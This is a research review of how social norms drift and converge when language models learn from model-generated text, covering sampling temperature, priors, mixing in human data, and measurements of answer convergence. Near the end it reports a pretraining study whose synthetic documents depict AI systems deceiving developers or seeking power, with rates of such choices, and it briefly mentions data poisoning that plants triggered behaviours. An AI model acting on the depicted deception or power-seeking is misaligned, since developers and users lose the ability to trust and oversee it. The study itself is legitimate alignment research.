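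M can also be much smaller than the size of a corpus suggests. The model that Seddik and colleagues analyse learns each context separately, so M counts only the passages about one context. If the next corpus has five passages on whether visitors to a certain monastery keep their shoes on, a norm with a 30% share has a 17% chance of appearing in none of them. A real language model pools what it learns from similar contexts, so it would still have an answer, though perhaps the answer for monasteries in general.

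Longer patterns are lost more easily than single words. Riis ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, with a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 generations of full replacement, 41% to 47% of the original words survived, but only 17% to 21% of the three-word sequences did. When the model had no record of a pair of words, it used shorter, more common patterns instead, and the prose became more generic. If norms behave the same way, "shoes off, except at parties" should lose its exception before the rule itself disappears.

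Trained networks follow the theory of drift closely in some cases and loosely in others. In 100 runs, Benati and colleagues repeatedly trained a small network on its own output, in a task with 30 possible states. The first state to disappear did so after 311 generations on average, and the spread of these times across runs was statistically indistinguishable from what drift theory predicts. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) found that two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. A network that generated images concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted. Adding a temperature to the drift model was enough to reproduce this faster loss.

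### Sampling below temperature 1, repeated

In a chain of models, each generation multiplies a norm's log-odds by f = 1/T, so after t generations the log-odds are f^t times their original value. At T = 0.7, a minority norm with a 30% share falls to 23%, 15%, 8%, 3% and 0.6% over five generations. A single generation at a temperature of 0.17 would produce the same total drop. By the ninth generation, the norm's expected share is below one in a billion, so even a corpus with a million relevant passages will almost certainly have lost it.

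In this example the norm shrinks because its only rival has 70%. Repeated sampling favours the most common variant, whether or not it has a majority. If the other 70% were instead split among fourteen norms with 5% each, the 30% norm would be the most common, and at T = 0.7 it would rise to 48%, 73% and 93% over three generations.

Human learners can show a similar pattern. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) describes an experiment by Hudson Kam and Newport in which adults learned an invented language. Each noun appeared with its main determiner (a small word like "the") 60% of the time and with other determiners the rest of the time. Learners exposed to two other determiners used the main one about 70% of the time, and those exposed to sixteen used it nearly 90% of the time. A conformist exponent of 1.5 gives 72% and 88%, so one exponent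 fits both groups fairly well. But it does not fit everything people do. In a 1957 study by Gardner, cited in the same paper, people who watched two lights flash in a 70:30 ratio matched that ratio in their guesses, and over-predicted the most common light only when there were three lights.

Patterns of text compete within each context, as they do in a single generation. Riis solves the extreme case, in which every model always writes the most likely continuation. Two patterns can then both persist only if they never pass through the same context. Models can therefore retain different norms indefinitely for Japan and for a country where guests keep their shoes on, as long as the text always makes clear which country it is about.

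These calculations describe a closed chain. Now let a share s of every corpus be synthetic and the rest be new human text, in which the norm has a constant share h. If the norm's share in one corpus is x, its share in the next is

x′ = (1 − s)h + s·g(x), where g(x) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

With h = 30%, s = one half and T = 0.7, the norm's share of the corpus falls to 26%, 24% and 23%, and settles near 22%. The models themselves express it less often than that, about 14% of the time, because the human half of the corpus keeps the average up. The outcome depends heavily on the synthetic share:

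| Synthetic share | Norm's share of the corpus, in the long run | Norm's share of model output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 23% |
| 25% | 28% | 20% |
| 50% | 22% | 14% |
| 75% | 11% | 5% |
| 90% | 4% | 1% |

If the synthetic share s is below the temperature T, the corpus settles at the same mixture wherever it starts. When two corpora have slightly different shares of a variant, the difference one generation later is s·g′(x) times as large, where the slope g′(x) equals f·g(1 − g)/(x(1 − x)). For f above 1, sampling moves every share away from one half, so g(1 − g) is no larger than x(1 − x) and the slope never exceeds f. Since f = 1/T, a synthetic share below the temperature means that s·f is below 1. Any two corpora then grow more alike with every generation and can approach only one mixture. This derivation is the author's own. Riis proves that populations of models with different temperatures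 have at least one stable mixture, but leaves open whether they can have several. The condition here covers only two variants, one context and human opinion that does not change.

When s is above T, the mix of norms in a corpus can depend on its past. If human writers are evenly split, the corpus moves towards whichever norm is already ahead. With human support at 30% and T = 0.7, a second stable mixture appears once the synthetic share passes about 85%. If 90% of each corpus is synthetic and 70% of human writers have long favoured taking shoes off, the corpus expresses that norm 96% of the time. If human support then drops to 30%, the corpus falls to 88% and stays there. With half the corpus synthetic, it would have fallen to 22%.

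All this assumes that people form their views independently of the models. If people adopt norms from model output, h changes too, and human text does less to keep the models' norms stable.

### The learner's own bias

The proof by Griffiths and Kalish concerns learners who start with a prior, the probability they give to each possible belief before they see any evidence. Each learner reads what the previous one wrote, combines it with the prior by Bayes' rule, draws one belief at random from the resulting probabilities, and writes for the next. Suppose the prior gives "shoes off" a probability of 60%, and the current learner has a 60% chance of holding that belief. The next learner's assumptions about what the writer believes, and what it would write given each belief, are then correct. Averaged over the texts it might read, the next learner therefore also has a 60% chance of drawing "shoes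 off". If every text also leaves every belief some chance, the probabilities gradually approach the prior, whatever the first learner believed. Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to draw from complicated distributions, alternates in the same way between drawing one variable given another and the reverse.

For example, if each learner writes one statement that matches its belief 80% of the time, and the first person in the chain is certain that shoes stay on, the next four learners believe in "shoes off" with probabilities of 39%, 53%, 57% and 59%. If each writes five statements instead, the chain still ends at 60%, but more slowly. Each generation then closes about a fifth of the remaining distance, compared with about two thirds when each learner writes one statement.

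The prior has less influence when each generation learns from more text. A pretraining corpus may contain so much about a common norm that the prior hardly matters within any realistic number of generations. The prior should matter much more for norms that little text covers, and in chains where each model is given only a short passage in its prompt.

Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners always choose the likeliest belief, the outcome depends on the amount of text as well as on the prior. In the shoe example, a learner who reads one statement believes it, so the chain spends half its time on each norm and the prior has no effect. A learner who reads two statements may find that they contradict each other. The prior then breaks the tie, which keeps the chain on "shoes off" 90% of the time. Any prior between 50% and 80% gives these same two results, so a preference of 51% has as much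 effect as one of 79%, and a faint bias can become a near-universal norm.

Ren and colleagues extended this approach to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They treat a model that learns from examples in its prompt as approximately Bayesian, and argue that subtle biases grow as models pass examples to one another.

Even a large majority may not protect a tradition from a bias that all learners share. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) reports that in an earlier model by Morgan and Thompson, shared biases tended to overrule conformity unless the conformity was strong. The paper's equations show why. Each learner picks a value on a scale, such as how much to give to a common fund, by averaging what it observes with a prior that everyone shares. The prior moves the group's average, while conformity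 only narrows the spread of behaviour around it. Suppose each learner observes ten people, the spread stays constant, and the prior's variance is ten times that of the population. The prior then has a weight of only 1% per generation, but after 100 generations it has removed 63% of the difference between two groups.

A calculation made for this report shows how strong conformity has to be to preserve one of two discrete norms. It assumes that everybody starts by keeping their shoes on, but that in each generation a fixed fraction of those who would have adopted this norm adopt "shoes off" instead. Without conformity, any such fraction eventually erases the tradition, and a fraction of 5% halves the tradition's share every 13 or 14 generations. The tradition can survive a fraction of up to about 3% with f = 1.11 (equivalent to T = 0.9), and up to about 9% with f = 1.43 (T = 0.7). Above these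 limits it disappears, despite starting with unanimous support.

Manning and colleagues conclude that arbitrary human traditions last mostly because of reinforcement, meaning that people who follow the group's norm do better than people who don't. Reinforcement can come from punishment, as when Turkana men in East Africa beat age-mates who fail to join a cattle raid, or from the ordinary advantage of speaking the local language. A chain of pretrained models has no comparable reinforcement. Unless someone rewards later models for keeping a tradition, a shared bias should displace it more easily than it would in a human group.

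Developers do reward models, and in the theory a small reward can outweigh a good deal of conformity. Suppose reward training adds c to a norm's log-odds in every generation, before sampling divides them by T. The norm then gains if its log-odds exceed −c/(1 − T). At T = 0.7, a 30% minority grows once c exceeds 0.25. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption and with β at 0.1, this shift requires only 50.6% of raters to prefer the norm. This is again the author's own derivation, and it applies to the optimum of the training objective, which real training may not reach, and to a closed chain in which every generation's raters lean the same way. But it suggests that raters' preferences could affect the direction of norm drift more than the initial majority does.

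Copying errors can push a trait in the opposite direction from selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) uses the Price equation, which splits any change in a trait's population average into a part due to who gets copied and a part due to how copying alters the trait. In one simulation, 1,000 singers per generation each learned from five others, preferring virtuosos with elaborate songs, but they forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. Songs became steadily simpler over 20 generations, although selection favoured complexity throughout. Similarly, giving extra weight to sources that qualify their claims carefully could fail to preserve those qualifications if every model in a chain drops a few of them.

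Transformation can also look like faithful copying. In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) simulated populations of items that each new generation altered, usually toward the same central form. The populations became stable without accurate copying or any preference among the items. If ten generations of models recommend taking shoes off, the norm may have passed from each to the next, or each model may have arrived at it from a different starting point. Starting another chain with the opposite norm would distinguish these explanations.

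Measuring a learner's bias well is not enough to predict where a chain of learners will end. Ferdinand and colleagues found that people reduced variety more when they had to keep track of more things, and when those things were words instead of marbles. But when the researchers worked out what would happen over several generations, the long-run effects did not correspond one-to-one with these individual biases.

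### What maintains variety

Gilestro treats real data as the counterpart of immigration. In his model, each learner trains on n samples of its parent's output and m fresh samples of real data. Without the real samples, drift would eventually leave a single variant. With them, diversity settles at a level that depends almost entirely on m, as long as m is much smaller than n:

diversity kept ≈ 2m / (2m + 1)

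Including one real sample in each generation's training data preserves two thirds of the real data's diversity, and ten preserve 95%, whether the model trains on two hundred samples or two million.

Tracing two passages from the current corpus back through their ancestors shows why N, the number of passages per generation, drops out. At each step, the two lines meet in the same ancestor with a probability of about 1/N, and the passages then express the same norm. With a probability of about 2m/N, where m is the number of real samples per generation, one of the lines reaches a real sample first, and the passages are then as likely to differ as two real ones. Only the ratio of these probabilities matters, and N cancels out of it. Conservation biologists have long had a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing its genetic variety.

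Seddik and colleagues derived a formula for a slightly different case, in which every generation reuses the same N real samples. The formula approaches 2(N − 1)/(2N + 1) after many generations when the text is overwhelmingly synthetic. This is Gilestro's rule with a small deduction for whatever the first sample missed. The result is 86% with ten samples, and the deduction becomes negligible with many. However, reusing the same text cannot bring back a norm that was missing from the original sample.

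The share of outputs that follow a norm can vary even when diversity stays high. With ten real samples per generation, a norm with 30% support in the real data fluctuates around 30% with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Reducing this to 2 points takes about 260 real samples. Both figures follow from Gilestro's formula, because any average shortfall in diversity reflects the variance of the shares. Seddik and colleagues likewise distinguish preserving diversity from staying close to the first model. They can guarantee that models stay close only when the synthetic samples are exponentially fewer than the real ones, but this is a cautious bound and not an estimate of when models start to move away.

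The average also doesn't show whether a particular rare norm survives. If a norm makes up a share p of the real data, the probability that it appears at least once among m real samples is about 1 − e^(−mp). A norm held by one writer in a thousand has only a 63% chance per generation of appearing in a thousand real samples, and raising that to 95% requires three thousand. Gilestro points out that these sample sizes are a lower bound, since a norm that appears in the real samples can still be lost when the next learner samples from the whole pool.

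The samples must also be about the right subject. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and either put all the real data into one topic or spread the same amount evenly across all ten. Concentrating the data preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it out preserved 7%. So even a large amount of human-written text about chemistry does not help preserve norms about shoes.

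Gilestro's tests in trained networks confirm that real data help, but they do not show whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training set. Testing that would require holding the number fixed while the training set grows. An image network that trained on its own drawings of handwritten digits started with thirty kinds of drawing and had only one after fifteen generations. When about 10% of each training set consisted of real digits, all thirty kinds survived. Real data also slowed the decline in two networks that generated sequences, though the benefit grew more gradually than in the exact model.

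Gilestro cites, as further support, a study of data poisoning in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones trained on twenty times as much text. But such a behaviour typically has a trigger that rarely appears elsewhere in the corpus, so few other documents teach the model to respond to it differently. A minority norm about shoes, by contrast, competes with the majority norm whenever the subject comes up.

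This difference matters because the count rule corrects only drift. Under repeated low-temperature sampling, the outcome depends on the share of human text. At T = 0.7 and with 90% synthetic text, a 30% norm ends up at 4% of the corpus, whether the human tenth contains a hundred relevant passages or a hundred million. Gilestro's image network, which favoured its most common outputs, needed about twice the share of real data that the exact model did. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, report a more severe case. They repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures and found that a setting called guidance had the biggest influence on how fast quality declined. Guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, much as a low temperature does for text. Their measure of error doubled within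 six rounds even when 90% of the training images were real. Image quality is very different from moral variety, but the result shows that plentiful real data may not offset a distortion that every generation repeats.

Variety also depends on what people choose to publish. Riis compares text that merely mirrors the existing corpus with text that meets an outside standard, and finds that mirroring erases patterns that span more words than the models can take in at once. In a matched experiment with five symbols and models that worked from three-symbol sequences, the long-range structure had almost disappeared after 40 generations of mirroring. Under the outside standard, it levelled off at 2.57 bits per five-symbol block, out of a possible 4.64.

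An ordinary editor would have less effect than the outside standard did in this experiment. In the second condition, 80% of each new corpus came from a fixed target that already contained the long-range structure, so the standard worked much like a steady supply of human text. Current language models also process far more than three symbols at a time, so the patterns at risk from mirroring would be much longer than a rule about shoes and its exception.

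More importantly for norms, a standard preserves what it favours. In Riis's equations, selection multiplies each continuation's probability by its chance of acceptance, so it acts as a content bias. If editors accept texts supporting one norm twice as often as texts supporting the other, a disfavoured norm with 30% support falls to 18%, 10% and 5% over three generations. A standard of factual accuracy, applied evenly, does not favour either shoe norm, so drift and sampling still determine what happens to both. When the standard is agreement with other models, it can remove variety by itself. Gilestro simulated 60 agents that advanced by agreeing with one another, and they converged on a confident but wrong consensus, though he notes that such a rule is bound to produce this result. To protect a minority norm, a standard would have to favour rarity itself or require each corpus to represent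 the views people hold.

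## Measurements: how far existing models over-represent majority views

To test the conformist prediction on a finished model, researchers need to know each norm's share of the relevant training text and its share of the model's answers. The share of answers is easy to measure. For the share of training text, researchers usually substitute a survey, which counts people instead of passages. A gap between a model's answers and a survey can therefore reflect who writes the text as well as how models learn from it.

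### The spread of answers within a country

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to answer as individual respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general outlook, and ended with one of six survey questions. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries. For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the respondents' own answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the respondents' do, and 0 means the model gives the same answer for every respondent.

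Part of the study followed one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, through its training. Other developers built an assistant, Tulu 3, from this base model in three stages. They tuned it first on example answers (supervised tuning) and then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and finally rewarded it on tasks with checkable solutions. Ziaei further tuned the second-stage version on 15 other questions from the survey.

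| Stage | All 12 countries | 5 Western countries | 7 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference tuning | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Rewards for checkable tasks | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference tuning, then survey tuning | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised tuning halved the spread, and survey tuning accounted for nearly all the further loss. After survey tuning, the ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 in each Western country but only 0.11 in Nigeria.

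The base model's 1.22 means that its answers vary more than people's do, so it isn't copying them faithfully either. Some of that variation is noise. The base model matched the respondent's actual answer 50.3% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always gives each question's most common answer. Even so, supervised tuning moved the model's answers further from people's. Ziaei measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance rose from 0.52 to 0.71, and survey tuning brought it back down to 0.55. The survey-tuned model was about as close to people as the base model was, with less than half the spread.

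All the figures in the table come from runs at a temperature of zero, so any variety in the answers must come from differences between the descriptions. Those descriptions explain little of how people differ. Ziaei estimates that even a perfect predictor of the average answer for each description would have a ratio of only about 0.31. A ratio of 0.50 is therefore unremarkable, but the ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fall below the corresponding estimates for those countries, so the model failed to reproduce even the differences that the descriptions do predict.

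Raising the temperature gives better evidence. If a survey-tuned model had learned how divided people are, and a temperature of zero hid this, sampling at a temperature of 1 would bring the spread back. In Tulu, the ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. In a smaller survey-tuned model from the Qwen family, it rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Only 3.7% of Tulu's answers changed, which implies that the model gave its most likely answer a probability of about 96% on average. By comparison, an average of 63% of respondents in a country gave the most common answer to a question. The excess is therefore in the probabilities the model learned, and sampling alone cannot explain it. Ziaei ran this check only on the two survey-tuned models and only up to a temperature of 1.

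The tuning method probably explains much of this excess. Ziaei's preference tuning treated each respondent's answer as better than a different answer from someone else, with β at 0.05. In theory, this raises the odds among respondents to the power of 20, so a model that starts out neutral between two answers would give the one chosen by 55% of respondents 98% of the time. In another run, Ziaei rewarded the Qwen model for each answer in proportion to how common that answer was among people in the same country. A model gets the most reward under this scheme by always giving the most common answer, rather than by matching the spread of public opinion. In that run, the ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

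Training on survey data need not have this effect. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used more than 3,000 questions from American polls to train models to reproduce a group's whole distribution of answers. On unseen questions, the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and real opinion was 32% to 46% smaller than with the best alternative methods.

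The most complete loss of variety in Ziaei's study concerns a moral norm. The survey asks, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The survey-tuned Tulu answered 1, "never", for all 1,544 respondents. GPT-4o, without survey tuning, also gave everyone the same answer. "Never" is the most common answer worldwide, though the average in Kenya is 3.44. Developers would also want an assistant to answer "never", so the result fits a content bias as well as it fits conformity. The Qwen model, tuned the same way on the same survey, kept all of the human spread on this question, so the survey data alone cannot have made Tulu give the same answer for everyone.

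### Knowing a minority view and voicing it

A model whose answers never include a minority view may still be able to estimate how many people hold it. Ziaei asked GPT-4o to estimate the distribution of answers to each question among people who fit a description, then drew answers from that distribution. On the question about wife-beating, the ratio rose from 0 to 1.02. But the estimates were rough. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, the estimated distributions were twice as wide as the real ones.

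In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared these two abilities in three base models and their post-trained versions, using 59 questions on economic issues from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. In one test, the model answered interview questions in its own words as a member of the public or of a group such as Republicans, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. In the other, the model stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table shows the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the public's or the group's, averaged over seven conditions.

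| Model | Base, answering as people | Post-trained, answering as people | Base, stating percentages | Post-trained, stating percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Post-training made every model worse at answering as people do, but made the two larger models better at describing how people answer. When the post-trained Qwen model answered as people, its distribution was wrong for 46% of answers, but when it described how people answer, the distribution it gave was wrong for only 21%. Grief-Albert and colleagues had the post-trained models answer as people at a temperature of 1.5, which should itself make rare answers more likely. So high temperatures did not restore variety in ordinary assistants either.

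Base models avoid settling on one answer, but they reproduce the actual division of opinion only approximately. Splitting the answers equally among the four options would be wrong for 27.1% of them, and the base models had a lower error rate in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They did better than the equal split in 20 of 21 when the measure gave credit for near misses, such as "somewhat" instead of "very".

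Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70%. Either stereotyping or conformity within each group would explain the exaggeration. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, conformity with an exponent of 2 turns these shares into 69% and 31%, which nearly doubles the gap.

Speaking for a minority on request is an ability that falls between stating the minority's share and voicing its view unprompted. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how training affects this ability. They tuned three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group, and tested them on unseen questions. Under supervised tuning, the models soon gave the trained side's answer to nearly every neutral question.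 They lost the ability to answer for the other side on request more gradually. When a model failed to do this, it usually could no longer identify which of two answers belonged to the other side. Much less often, it could still identify the answer but refused to give it.

Training the models only to identify which answer fits which side restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. So a developer could in principle keep a firm default without losing the minority view. Deployed assistants may lose less of this ability, though, because the original training was deliberately one-sided and ordinary post-training combines many aims. The default answers matter most for passing on norms, because people rarely ask for a view they have never heard of.

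### One answer from many

Opinions are hard to count in text, so *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 language models on a simpler task. Each model answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. Any tree is correct, so models can be accurate without agreeing. Yet in 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, for example, and carrot 92% of the vegetables. When the prompt was to pick a word, 46% of replies were "serendipity". Oak was just as dominant when models could reply at length, so the one-word limit did not produce the agreement in general.

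People's answers vary much more. When American undergraduates listed examples of each category around 2004, 31% named an oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that both sources cover, and the most common answer's share averaged 69% for models and 36% for students. The tasks differed, since the students were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group of people would probably have varied even more.

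Models also rarely gave some answers that many people give. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 replies from models. If the relevant text resembled the students' answers, it would take a large exponent to produce this gap. For example, if 31% of the text named an oak and the other 69% were split evenly among ten other trees, raising oak to 95% would take an exponent of about 3.5, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.29. Parikh requested a temperature of 1, but many of the services ignored this setting, so their actual temperatures are unknown.

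Exaggeration of people's most common answers cannot be the whole explanation. In 14 categories, Parikh had the full distribution of the students' answers and gave each model one vote. The students and the models had the same leading answer in only five. An exponent above 1 widens the leader's advantage but never changes the order, so something other than conformity must have put a different answer first in the other nine. In some categories, the students' answers also poorly represent the models' training text. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models, which have no home country, named it twice in 820 replies.

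Word frequency in general text explains the models' choices even less well. The models' leading answer was also the most frequent word among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot", but it appeared in only 4 of 828 replies. Raising word frequencies to any positive power could not make "carrot" the favourite, because "potato" would still rank above it. Choosing among the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would give the leading answers an average share of 12%, but their actual share was 63%.

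But in pretraining, a model learns how often a word appears in a particular context, not just how often it appears overall. Most written mentions of potatoes are probably in recipes, restaurant reviews and news about harvests. The relevant frequency for this prompt is how often "carrot" follows a request for a vegetable or a phrase such as "vegetables like". Word counts also combine different meanings, so the count for the flower "rose" includes the past tense of "rise".

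Nobody has counted these contexts, but a base model's probabilities provide an estimate. Parikh took about six leading answers per category and checked which one several base models gave the highest probability after a plain question. This matched the most common answer among the 105 models in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. So frequency in context remains a plausible explanation of which answer becomes most common, although a base model's preferences could also come from imperfect learning or from chatbot replies in its training data.

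### Whether convergence starts in the base model

Parikh's tests on OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, mostly suggest that post-training strengthens a preference for oak that the base model already has, rather than creating one. The base model ranked the census's leading answer first among the candidates in 68% of categories, and the supervised version did so equally often. But the leading answer's average share of the candidates' probability rose from 44% to 58%. Raising each candidate's probability to an exponent above 1 and rescaling would likewise sharpen the probabilities without changing their order. If the other five candidates split the rest evenly, the exponent would be about 1.4.

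How much sharpening occurs depends on the developer. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share the same base, but one gave the same reply all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while the other did so in only 7. The difference must come from training after the base model.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that supervised tuning reveals and amplifies convergence already latent in the base model. In one experiment, they asked base models to complete metaphors. After the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band. When they put "Sure! Happy to help" before the opening, 87% of its completions compared time to a river. A phrase typical of assistants was enough to make the base model converge on one metaphor, without any further training.

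Fortier and colleagues also tuned the same base model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each topic they planned to test. When the example used the comparison the model already produced most often, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of its later answers. When the example used the model's sixth most common comparison, the share was 1% to 12%. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect. They conclude that supervised tuning can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

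This conclusion is too strong. In their own results, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to adopt it. The pattern can also arise without any special resistance to new ideas, because any fixed addition to the log-odds raises the probability of common answers more. A shift of 3 raises an answer from 20% to 83%, but another from 0.1% to only 2%.

"Serendipity" is a similar case. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts, and the supervised version chose it 14% of the time. The word could have had a probability of about 1% in the base model, so it is hard to say whether tuning introduced the preference or amplified it. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million tuning examples. In some of these, a simulated tool was supposed to return random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often.

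Much of the other evidence for convergence relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. When two texts have similar meanings, their embeddings have a cosine similarity close to 1. Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this measure to argue that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". They treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11.

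Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same prompt will look similar. They reanalysed the original responses and picked out pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original analysis exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

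The objection also weakens Fortier and colleagues' finding that answers after supervised tuning mostly have similarities above 0.7. It does not affect their counts of rivers and sandwiches, or the census, which compares exact words. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the metaphors by content, 90% of the original responses compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images. They point out that people have favoured the same metaphor since Heraclitus, so nobody can tell whether models exaggerate the preference without matching answers from people. A small attempt to collect such answers failed because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

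Models can produce the less common metaphors when prompted. Asking for startling imagery, or for something other than what most models would say, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of classifiable answers. But models can also often give the same answer when asked for something original. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

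### Whether the pattern can prove conformity

Biologists who study social learning in animals have the same difficulty inferring a learning rule from a pattern. If learners conform, a plot of the chance of adopting a behaviour against its frequency forms an S-shaped curve, below the diagonal for rare behaviours and above it for common ones. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated ten learning rules and found that two rules without conformist bias also produced S-shaped curves. Under one rule, all individuals in a population preferred the same variant for its own sake. Under the other, they copied at random from a small fixed group of demonstrators, which soon becomes uniform by chance, and the population follows.

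Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, replied that the first result was an artefact. Every simulated population started with an even split, so the preferred variant soon became the majority, and the curve combined populations that preferred A with populations that preferred B. In an example using their own formula, individuals always adopt the variant they prefer when they meet it, but adopt the other only 20% of the time. A variant with 70% support then rises to 87% if it is the preferred one and falls to 53% if it is not. If common variants are always the preferred ones, the data look like conformity with an exponent of 2.2. If preference is unrelated to support, the two results average to 70% and no bias appears.

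Smaldino and colleagues confirmed that a small group of demonstrators can produce an S-shaped curve, but only in populations of up to 100 with no more than five demonstrators, whom a researcher could easily spot. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) responded in *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'* that such groups are not exceptional in animal research. They also suggested that population patterns may be better at ruling out learning rules than at proving them. They included a calculation meant to show that a well-known study of great tits could have found an S-shaped curve without conformity. In *Author Correction* (2019), they withdrew that calculation because they had misread a threshold, but left their conclusions unchanged.

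Smaldino and colleagues argue convincingly that animals' preferences need not match what the majority does, since a new technique starts out rare however good it is. But raters tend to like norms that are already common, so preferences and majorities often coincide for norms. A plot of models' answers against survey shares could therefore form an S-shaped curve without any conformity, as happened in the simulations that Smaldino and colleagues considered unrealistic.

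A small group of demonstrators is implausible in pretraining, where millions of people supply the text, but plausible in later training. A few teams write the example answers and rating guidelines, and developers also train models on the output of other models. DeepSeek trained the more repetitive of its two V3 versions partly on answers from its own reasoning model. If many of the 105 models in the census learned from the same few sources, they could agree on "serendipity" even if none of them favours majorities.

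Measurements of over-representation also depend on the period they cover. Smaldino and colleagues found that random copying can look like conformity when researchers count all past behaviour, but not when they count only recent behaviour. A training corpus is close to a complete record of the past. If opinion has been moving towards today's majority view, that view has a smaller share of the corpus than of a current survey, so comparing the model with the survey will understate how far the model exaggerates the view's share of the corpus.

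Acerbi and colleagues recommend measuring preferences in animals that have had no demonstrators. Language models have no exact equivalent, because a model without training text has no opinions to measure. But to study what post-training adds, researchers can start from the base model and look for questions where raters dislike its most likely answer. Conformity would make that answer more likely after post-training, while content bias would make it less likely.

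## Training experiments: changing what a model reads and whom it trusts

Comparing a finished model's answers with survey responses doesn't show what caused any differences. To find the cause, researchers can train several models that differ only in part of their training text and ask them the same questions. Pretraining is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than current commercial ones.

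### How much text it takes

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model behaves the way its training text describes AI systems behaving. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. They trained one model on the ordinary corpus and another on a version filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. Other models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one set of these documents and badly in the other, for instance by deceiving its developers.

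Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, and the worse action gave the AI more power, resources or security. The researchers had written documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The table shows how often the models chose the worse action on these questions when the prompt told them they were an AI. Every model received the same post-training, which was about two million example conversations followed by preference training.

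| Synthetic text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| None, and most AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout training | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour, in the last 9% only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behaviour, in a short extra stage | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good behaviour, throughout training | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour, in the last 9% only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
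| Good behaviour, in a short extra stage | 0.9% | 14.4% |

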